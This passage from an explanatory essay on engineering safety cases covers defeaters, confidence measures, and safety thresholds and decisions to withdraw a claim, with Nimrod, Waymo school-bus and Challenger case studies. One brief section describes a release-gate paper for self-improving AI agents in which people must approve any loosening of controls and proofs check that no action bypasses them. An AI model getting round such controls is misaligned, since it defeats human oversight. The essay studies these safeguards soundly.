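      - Sn1, solution: A proof about the control software.
    - G3, goal: The command fails to reach the actuator on no more than 1 in 10,000 signals.
      - Sn2, solution: 30,000 checks of the wire without a fault.
    - G4, goal: The valve fails to close fully within four seconds of the command on no more than 9 in 10,000 occasions.
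      - Sn3, solution: 3,400 closures on a test rig without a failure.

The failure rates in G3 and G4 add up to 1 in 1,000, and G2 adds nothing to that total because it covers every signal. By the rule of three, each test record is just long enough to support its goal with 95% confidence.

### Three kinds of defeater

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. Suppose gas got past identical valves in the same conditions at another plant on 4 of 500 signals. At the claimed failure rate, four or more failures in 500 signals would happen less than 0.2% of the time. This is strong evidence against G1, but it doesn't show which part of the argument is wrong.

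An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the reasoning. Suppose the valve has a bypass pipe that maintenance staff sometimes leave open. Gas can then flow around the valve while the software, wire and valve all work perfectly, so G2, G3 and G4 no longer establish G1, even if they are all true.

An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. Suppose the position sensor on the test rig reads "closed" when the valve is only nine-tenths closed. Some of the 3,400 successes may then have been failures. G4 may still be true, but the tests are no longer a good reason to believe it.

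Authors use these terms slightly differently. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls doubts about evidence "undermining", while other authors also call them "undercutting".

| Open defeater | What it attacks | Claims left unsupported | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at another plant | G1 | G1 | Show that those valves carried wet gas, which C1 excludes |
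| Bypass pipe | S1 and A1 | G1 | Remove the pipe, or add a goal that it stays locked shut |
| Faulty position sensor | Sn3 | G4 and G1 | Compare the sensor with a flow meter and repeat the tests if necessary |

An unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported. If nobody checks the position sensor, G4 has no evidence. S1 needs all three smaller goals, so G1 loses its support as well, however good the proof and the wire checks are. G2 and G3 keep their support because they don't depend on the sensor. The valve may still be safe, but this argument gives no reason to believe it meets its limit.

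A defeater can itself be wrong. If the flow meter confirms the sensor's readings, the original tests count as evidence again, though a reviewer may ask who calibrated the flow meter. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends developing such doubts into small arguments that confirm or refute them, and keeping a record for later assessors. Without that record, the next reviewer has to investigate the sensor again or trust that somebody already has.

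### Confidence from removing doubts

In *Eliminative Induction*, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University proposed that the confidence a claim deserves depends on which defeaters, or reasons for doubting it, the developers have eliminated. The approach later became known as eliminative argumentation.

Suppose an engineer can think of four reasons why G4 might be false: ice on the valve stem, grit on the seat, a weak spring and the faulty position sensor. Another 1,000 closures with clean gas at room temperature would eliminate none of them, but a much smaller test with grit in the pipe might eliminate one. Goodenough and his colleagues would write this as a move from 0|4 to 1|4, meaning that one of four identified doubts is gone. If someone then thinks of a fifth doubt, the score becomes 1|5, even though the valve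 hasn't changed.

The score counts trivial and serious doubts equally, so a supplier could improve it by listing and eliminating many trivial ones. A doubt may also be only partly eliminated. Fifty successful closures with grit only rule out failure rates above about 6% in those conditions. If grit reaches the valve on 1 signal in 100, it could still cause failures on about 6 in 10,000 signals, which is two-thirds of the failures that G4 allows. An assessor therefore needs to know what each elimination established, as well as how many doubts were eliminated.

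The main benefit of this method is that developers have to look for ways their system could be unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company, which makes operating systems for cars and other equipment, added the method to GSN. The method asks engineers preparing a case to record every doubt and argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, helps them find faults. The paper is the company's account of its own experience and doesn't establish how many more faults the method finds.

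### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) keep the usual positive argument but set stricter rules for it. They want each reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Where developers can't achieve this, they have to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention.

In the valve case, G2, G3 and G4 establish G1 only if A1 is also true. Ordinary GSN lets the author state A1 as an assumption, without evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby would make it a "side claim" that needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for every route the gas could take. An engineer who followed the pipes to collect that evidence would probably find the bypass. Early in design, before the evidence exists, a software tool can insert an unsupported claim that something is missing, and this claim stays visible until somebody deals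 with it.

Their rule for evidence resembles Mayo's requirement for a severe test. Evidence must help to distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if *c* is false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose a sound position sensor passes a calibration check 99% of the time, and one that reports "closed" too early passes 5% of the time. Passing then scores (0.99 − 0.05) / (0.99 + 0.05), or about 0.9. But if the engineer does the check only with the valve fully closed, both sensors pass 99% of the time and the score is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such scores, because informally asking whether the evidence would be just as likely if the claim were false is often enough to expose useless evidence.

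They also point out that "passed N tests" is weak evidence of reliability unless the N successes came in a row and no failures occurred. Otherwise the supplier could leave out its failures, as in the earlier example of the twenty batches.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, which argues that the system does not meet its safety claim. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A fully independent team may waste time on irrelevant objections, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the original case and turning its claims into possible doubts.

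They call a case "indefeasible" when its developers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may stay open if the developers have examined them, judged that they don't change the decision, and recorded them as residual. For instance, an operator might accept a small chance that a rare kind of grit will jam the valve, if that chance is within the limit in G1. The developers could not leave the faulty position sensor as a residual doubt, because nobody could say how many of the tests had really succeeded.

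No search can prove that reviewers have noticed every important doubt about a safety case, but a developer can test the reviewers by planting known flaws in a copy of the case and counting how many they find. If they miss half of the planted flaws, their failure to find any in the original is poor evidence that it is sound. Even a good score might be misleading, since planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

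Reviewers with limited time should start with the safety requirements and what the proof leaves out. For the valve, these are the definition of harm and the bypass. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces modern aircraft accidents to missing or mistaken requirements, and it recommends countercases for frontier AI models too.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator deciding whether to approve a safety case would like to know how much confidence it deserves. Several researchers have proposed ways to calculate this from the confidence in each part. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of these techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (a 2016 NASA report, published as a journal article in 2017). They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made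 sense. For nine techniques, they found changes that produced implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

Six of the techniques let good evidence for one claim hide bad or missing evidence for another. A plain average shows how this can happen. If confidence is 99% in the software and the wire but zero in the valve, the average is 66%. With twenty parts, one at zero and the rest at 99%, the average is 94%. But the system needs every part, so the claim that it is safe has no more support than the least supported claim about a part.

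Graydon and Holloway demonstrated the problem with a technique that separately scores the support for a claim, the evidence against it, and the remaining uncertainty. In their version of the example, the system had 21 hazards and the top claim scored 0.801 for support. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that scored 0.05 for support and 0.90 against, support for the top claim fell only to 0.765.

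Next, they merged 19 of the other hazards into one without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. Support for the top claim fell from 0.765 to 0.079. Engineers often have some freedom in how they divide up hazards, so a supplier could turn an unacceptable case into an acceptable one by splitting the hazards it had dealt with well.

One technique for calculating confidence in a system's safety gave almost the same result whether or not engineers had found all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell from 90% to 86%. Another technique relied on a questionnaire about whether information on staff competence was available. A long record of incompetence would count as information, so two incompetent engineers checking each other's work could receive a very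 high score.

Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that these examples don't show that probability theory is wrong. They argue that the inventors of a technique should have to show that it works, and that none had done so convincingly. The inventors of the questionnaire technique had asked 21 safety experts whether it would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. But the experts had only seen a presentation, and their agreement didn't measure whether assessments became more accurate.

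Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to check that the argument is logically sound before estimating confidence. If every reasoning step is deductive, the doubt about the top claim can't exceed the sum of the doubts about the evidence. For the valve, the 5% doubts about G3 and G4 add up to 10%. The tree therefore supports G1 with only 90% confidence, not the 95% originally claimed, even ignoring doubts about the proof and A1. One remedy is to halve each doubt to 2.5%, which takes about 36,900 wire checks and 4,100 closures without a failure.

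Missing evidence always shows up in this method's total, because a part with no support adds a doubt of 100%. But the total can greatly overstate the doubt in a large case. With 50 pieces of evidence and a 1% doubt about each, the doubts add up to 50%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one piece is wrong is about 40%. If they all come from a single worry about the laboratory that ran the tests, it is 1%. SRI International's *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on software for this method, recommends using such figures to locate weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to decide whether to accept the whole case. This seems sensible, since no calculation includes doubts that nobody has thought of.

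### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for Nimrod XV230, the aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, contained many unresolved doubts, but the people who prepared it treated the aircraft as safe anyway. On 2 September, the crew received a fire warning within 90 seconds of refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the aircraft exploded six minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had caught fire on a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

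The aircraft's manufacturer had finished the safety case the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, adds that the manufacturer left 30% of the hazards "Unclassified".

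An open hazard is an unresolved defeater of the claim that the aircraft is safe. By the rule for the valve tree, even one serious open hazard would have left that claim unsupported, because the aircraft needed protection against every serious hazard. Work on the other hazards did nothing to stop fuel from reaching a hot pipe. An assessor who averaged over the hazards might still have concluded that the case was more than half finished.

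The review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. That record was also a poor guide to the aircraft's condition in 2006, because it was ageing and the air force had been using it much more heavily since the late 1990s.

The people who flew and maintained the aircraft were best placed to notice the problem, but Haddon-Cave found that none of those at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a slide presentation. He called safety cases of this kind self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe.

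He had a similar concern about GSN. Its top goal is usually that the system is safe, which can encourage authors to work backwards from the answer they want. He had also seen diagrams several yards long, and warned that people can find such complexity reassuring. A large diagram makes each claim easier to locate, but someone still has to check whether the evidence under it is good.

### Do safety cases encourage the wrong conclusion?

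Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the Nimrod's problems follow from the nature of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this and explain away evidence that doesn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in traditional hazard analysis. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a related "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safer.

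Defenders of safety cases accept the danger but think better practice can control it. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors that their task is to manage risk rather than assume safety. He wanted short documents written inside the armed forces, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on recorded defeaters and countercases. They note that outside reviewers are a good defence against confirmation bias but usually review the work late and only occasionally.

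The alternatives to safety cases have problems too. Engineers can follow detailed rules as thoughtlessly as the Nimrod's safety case was assembled. Graydon and Holloway recall that Britain adopted safety cases because a government committee found in the 1970s that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and were often out of date by the time they took effect or soon afterwards.

Leveson is right that a supplier's argument for its own product is weak evidence that nobody could find a fault in it. The defenders' reply is convincing only when somebody with the knowledge and incentive to find faults looks for them and can stop approval until the developer answers. Adding a "defeaters" section to the document doesn't guarantee this. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) finds good examples across industry but also many safety cases that companies don't use effectively. It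 is still unclear whether safety cases with an active search for defeaters prevent more accidents than other methods, because serious accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

### Catalogues of defeaters

Companies often record defeaters badly or not at all, so later reviewers can't tell what earlier ones considered. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a useful record. Several defeaters in the literature were too vague to use, amounting to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They turned the criteria into a standard form for recording what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the developers have responded.

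One of their example cards concerns a small drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining several sensors would make detection more reliable, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. According to the card, the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions, and the defeater is still open.

The card also makes gaps in the proposed remedy easier to see. It lists partly hidden objects and radar clutter as causes, but the remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may help with glare, which the card also mentions, but it can't remove radar clutter. The card states that some risk of missing another aircraft remains and that the remedy isn't available on every drone.

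Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards, covering seven systems, but they haven't yet studied whether the cards help reviewers find more faults. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Standard forms could make this easier by making a poor search look thorough. A reviewer can guard against it by looking for defeaters before reading the company's list.

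Language models can help reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time from two safety cases and asked it for defeaters. One case was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other was for a drone's battery. Human analysts had already identified 123 defeaters across the two cases. In each case, the model fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly matched more than a third. Overall, it missed 17 of the 123, or about 14%.

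The model also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging external interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, and the study didn't report what share of the suggestions was useful. The share matters because reviewers who have to read hundreds of poor suggestions may overlook a good one.

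GPT-3.5 did particularly poorly on defeaters aimed at unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether another signal at a similar frequency might be mistaken for it, but none of the model's suggestions addressed whether this was the right signal to monitor. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models would probably do much better, so these figures aren't a limit on what language models can find. A company could test a current model on its own safety cases by removing the known defeaters, asking the model to find them, and having engineers judge every new suggestion.

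## What should make an operator withdraw a safety claim?

Reviewers approve a safety case on the evidence they have at the time. Once the system is operating, it soon produces new evidence, some of which may contradict the case. An operator who has already decided which observations would count against the safety claim can act on them at once. Otherwise, the operator has to decide later, when stopping already means losing money and giving an awkward explanation.

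### Tying each claim to a measurement

UL 4600, a US safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to connect the safety case to data from operation. They do this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a quantity measured in operation, with a threshold tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Koopman, the standard's principal author, treats a breach of the threshold as evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been harmed. The average closing time of a plant's valves, for example, becomes an indicator only when someone states which value would contradict which claim.

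*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that must not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim is that the car stays at least one metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case is probably wrong. The operator therefore has to monitor both each car and the fleet as a whole.

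A plant could draw up the following list for the shutdown valve.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve closes within four seconds of the command | Closing time in the six-monthly test | 3.5 seconds | Shut the line and inspect the valve | Shift supervisor |
| The gas is dry | Moisture reading at the inlet | Any reading above the design limit | Shut the line until the gas is dry, then retest the valve | Control-room operator |
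| The bypass pipe stays locked shut | Inspections that find it open | One | Shut the line, lock the bypass and find out who opened it | Maintenance manager |
| At most 1 command in 10,000 fails to reach the actuator | Failed checks of the wire | Two in 1,000 checks | Withdraw the claim, replace the wire and test again | Plant safety manager |

The first threshold is stricter than the claim, so the operator can see that a valve is slowing down while it still works. The last threshold allows for chance. If the wire really fails once in 10,000 commands, two or more failures in 1,000 checks will happen less than 0.5% of the time.

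The people in the last column need the authority to stop the gas without asking permission from whoever would lose production. They also need to know what conditions would allow a restart, because otherwise a temporary restriction tends to end when somebody gets impatient.

### Indicators that warn before the harm

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as deaths or gas releases. A leading indicator measures something that should change before the harm, such as a valve's response time or how close a car passes to pedestrians. Only a leading indicator can prompt the operator to prevent the first irreversible harm, because even the lowest threshold on a count of deaths is reached only after someone has died.

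Counts of rare harm also take a long time to build up. In October 2025, the driverless-taxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At the average American death rate of 2013, a fleet driving that much would cause a death about every 46 weeks. A fleet three times as deadly would still take about 15 weeks on average to cause its first death, and the operator could not tell from one death which kind of fleet it had. But that autumn, school buses in Austin alone were recording about 1.5 violations a week by Waymo cars.

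A leading indicator is only useful if a breach makes the harm more likely, and the operator has to check this. Staff can also improve the indicator without making anything safer. If a manager's bonus depends on how quickly a valve closes in tests, someone may oil it on the morning of the test. Lagging indicators can expose these problems. If a plant has excellent test results but frequent gas releases, its tests are evidently measuring the wrong thing.

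Operators sometimes have good reason to keep a system running after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But they don't think people can rely on recovering from failures when the harm is irreversible or very serious for society. For systems that could cause such harm, they suggest using similar methods to detect near misses.

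### Choosing the threshold in advance

Suppose a taxi company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus on at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and its fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the company should expect one violation every five weeks on average. It could restrict its cars after two violations in a week, or after three.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a 36-week school year | Average wait for an alarm if the true rate is ten times higher |
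|---|---|---|
| Two or more violations in a week | 47% | 1.7 weeks |
| Three or more violations in a week | 4% | 3.1 weeks |

A fleet with ten times the claimed rate passes three or four buses before the alarm under the first rule, and about six under the second. The company can at least limit the disruption from false alarms. Its first response might be to keep cars off bus routes during school hours for a week while engineers watch the videos. It could also have a single violation trigger the alarm if a child was in the road.

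In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) applies the same discipline to software releases. Soni builds a runtime, the program in which AI agents act, and writes an automatic acceptance test for each new capability before writing the capability. Every release must also pass all the earlier tests. Soni runs the checker on deliberately broken models of the system too, because a pass is evidence only if the checker can reject a faulty model.

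One of Soni's rules would suit most safety performance indicators. The system may tighten its own policy automatically, but a person has to approve any loosening. A plant that adopted this rule would let any engineer lower the valve's 3.5-second threshold, but would require new evidence and approval from someone outside the team to raise it.

Soni acknowledges that the proof that no action can bypass the controls covers 291 states of a small model and leaves out the learned component that scores risk, and that all the results come from Soni's own tests. For live use, Soni describes thresholds for false alarms and for the time taken to escalate a problem, both fixed before launch, but acknowledges having no results for them yet. The paper is a good example of how to write such thresholds down, but we don't yet know whether an operator will obey them when they are inconvenient.

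### What 271 million miles can show

Waymo publishes more data than most operators. It says its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the figure for all injuries. The approximate counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published differences and percentages.

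| Type of crash | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | 3 | 58 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% (357 fewer) | 78 | 435 |
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | 185 | 1,025 |

The benchmark predicts 58 serious crashes, but only three occurred, and luck cannot plausibly explain the difference. If the benchmark is right, the data support a reduction in serious crashes of at least about 87%, with 95% confidence.

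An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Most of those crashes are much less serious. Waymo had the higher rate in only one of the four areas, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

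The mileage doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 human average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's car did not cause the crash, but a count that ignores fault includes it. That one death raises the upper 95% limit on Waymo's rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

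The averages also cover only the kind of driving that produced them. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison, with data through 2025, used human benchmarks for surface streets, which are weak evidence about freeways. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has changed its software many times, so no single version has driven 271 million miles. A new version can behave badly in one rare situation without visibly changing the average, as happened with school buses.

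### The school-bus violations

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses they were blocking. The new predictions sometimes caused this feature to treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave this explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

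Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report from Atlanta, where a Waymo had driven around the front of a bus as students were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that this was probably not the only incident. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

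On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that cameras on school buses had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours until it could "guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". The five later violations don't show whether the updates worked, because some cars may not have received them yet.

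Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, had a fix and would issue a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to stop. It also reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after the last car had received the update, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Its remedy was the update they already had, so there was evidence against the remedy before Waymo filed the recall.

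The next well-documented case was caused by a remote assistant's error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November update had changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against waiting for it, so it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

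Later that month the district's count reached 23 (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The fix may still have helped. The period after it lasted almost a year, compared with about two months between the faulty software's wide release and the fix. In Austin, the district counted 19 violations in the 13 weeks to 20 November and four in the next nine weeks, which included holidays. Violations probably became rarer there, but the claim that Waymo's cars now remain stopped for school buses was false. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026)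 noted that Waymo has said it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation.

To judge whether the remaining rate is acceptable, people need to know how often the cars meet stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the criteria Waymo uses to assess safety and the processes that could lead it to ground its fleet. These are the parts of a safety performance indicator. Waymo's monitoring had caught the behaviour early, but the company had not told the public how many violations would make it stop operating.

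As part of Waymo's defense, its chief safety officer told reporters that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo also told NHTSA that no collisions had resulted and that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. This evidence supports the broad claim that the cars are safer than human drivers, but it is much weaker support for the claim about buses, because a child may step out too close for any car to stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This may be a sensible benchmark, but it would be more convincing if Waymo had committed to it before the violations began.

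### Withdrawing part of a claim

An operator can also weaken a claim by limiting the conditions it covers. In spring 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes of several incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

The problem recurred when Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 vehicles and that staying off freeways is the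 only remedy so far.

No collision or injury had occurred in these incidents, so both the state and the company acted on a leading indicator. The return in June looks less careful. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 encounters without an entry to show that a car enters a closed lane on fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Waymo could run these encounters in simulation or with a safety driver, if the tests are realistic enough. An operator should set a condition like this when it imposes the restriction, before there is pressure to lift it.

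### How seal damage became a safety margin

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the design made no allowance for gas damaging them. But engineers who took apart boosters from earlier flights had repeatedly found eroded rings, and sometimes soot where gas had blown past the first ring.

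These were leading indicators, and they contradicted the design claim before anyone died. But officials at NASA, the US space agency, claimed "a safety factor of three", because gas had eroded a ring through a third of its radius on one flight, and in tests a ring failed only when someone cut it through a full radius.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, rejected this argument in an appendix to its report. He argued that if a bridge is built to carry a certain load without cracking, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. "Erosion and blow-by are not what the design expected", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on regulating AI. Nobody understood the process well enough to know that the next erosion would stop at a third. Engineers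 had a formula for predicting erosion, but some measured erosion was twice what it predicted.

The original claim was that gas would not damage the rings. When the first damage refuted it, people replaced it with a claim that the damage would stay small, and after gas had passed the first ring, with a claim that the second would hold. Each new claim fitted the latest flight because people had chosen it afterwards, much like the theories Popper criticised for being revised to escape refutation. Every safe landing then seemed to support the new claim.

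The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People repeatedly accept a departure from the standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and each step looked reasonable compared with the one before. She rejected the view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. This is more worrying for other operators than recklessness would be, because honest people following procedures can do the same. One defence is to compare each new observation with the original claim as well as with the most recent exception.

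A threshold for withdrawing a safety claim gives little protection if the person responsible for the schedule can waive it each time. After a space shuttle flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the first sealing ring in a booster's nozzle joint and damaged the second. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, imposed a formal launch constraint, meaning that no shuttle should fly until someone had resolved the problem or justified an exception. Marshall's booster manager then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

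### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The 24 safe flights before it could not settle the disagreement:

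| | Loss rate of 1 in 100 | Loss rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 flights without a loss | 79% | 99.98% |
| Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |

The perfect record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers'. It ruled out only loss rates above about 12%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. After the accident, which killed seven people, the evidence favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of almost 900. The damaged seals had been much better evidence than the landings, and they were available years before the accident.

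### Who has to prove what

On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a night well below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They recommended against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the data, and they had a point, because gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75 °F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Normally the contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove beyond doubt that this one was unsafe.

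When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. That evening nobody could prove whether the seals would work, so the shuttle would launch if the engineers had to prove danger and wait for warmer weather if the managers had to prove safety. The engineers' best argument, which they could make without predicting failure, was that the seals would be colder than on any earlier flight, so the earlier flight record did not cover this launch.

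Whoever bears the burden of proof also has to look for evidence. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which made the link with temperature look weak. The commission later included the undamaged flights. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63 °F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones less than 0.5% of the time. These data already existed, but the people who wanted to launch had not had to analyze them this way.

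*Affirmative safety* would require developers of high-risk AI to show that their risks stay below limits set by regulators, as the nuclear industry already does. As with the precautionary principle, though, the harm from waiting also counts. For Challenger, waiting would have meant little more than a delay. For Waymo, we can estimate the harm roughly from the company's own figures, which imply that its cars avoid about one serious crash every five million miles. By June 2026 they had driven 21 million miles in Austin. Even if half of those miles fell within the hours when the school district wanted the cars off the road, stopping during those hours for the whole period would have meant about two more serious crashes, and a pause of a few months would have meant less than one. This assumes that the average applies to Austin, where the independent study found Waymo doing worse than people.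 The harm seems small enough to justify keeping the cars away from children boarding buses while engineers tested the fix, but to be sure we would need to know how often the cars were passing buses and how dangerous that was.

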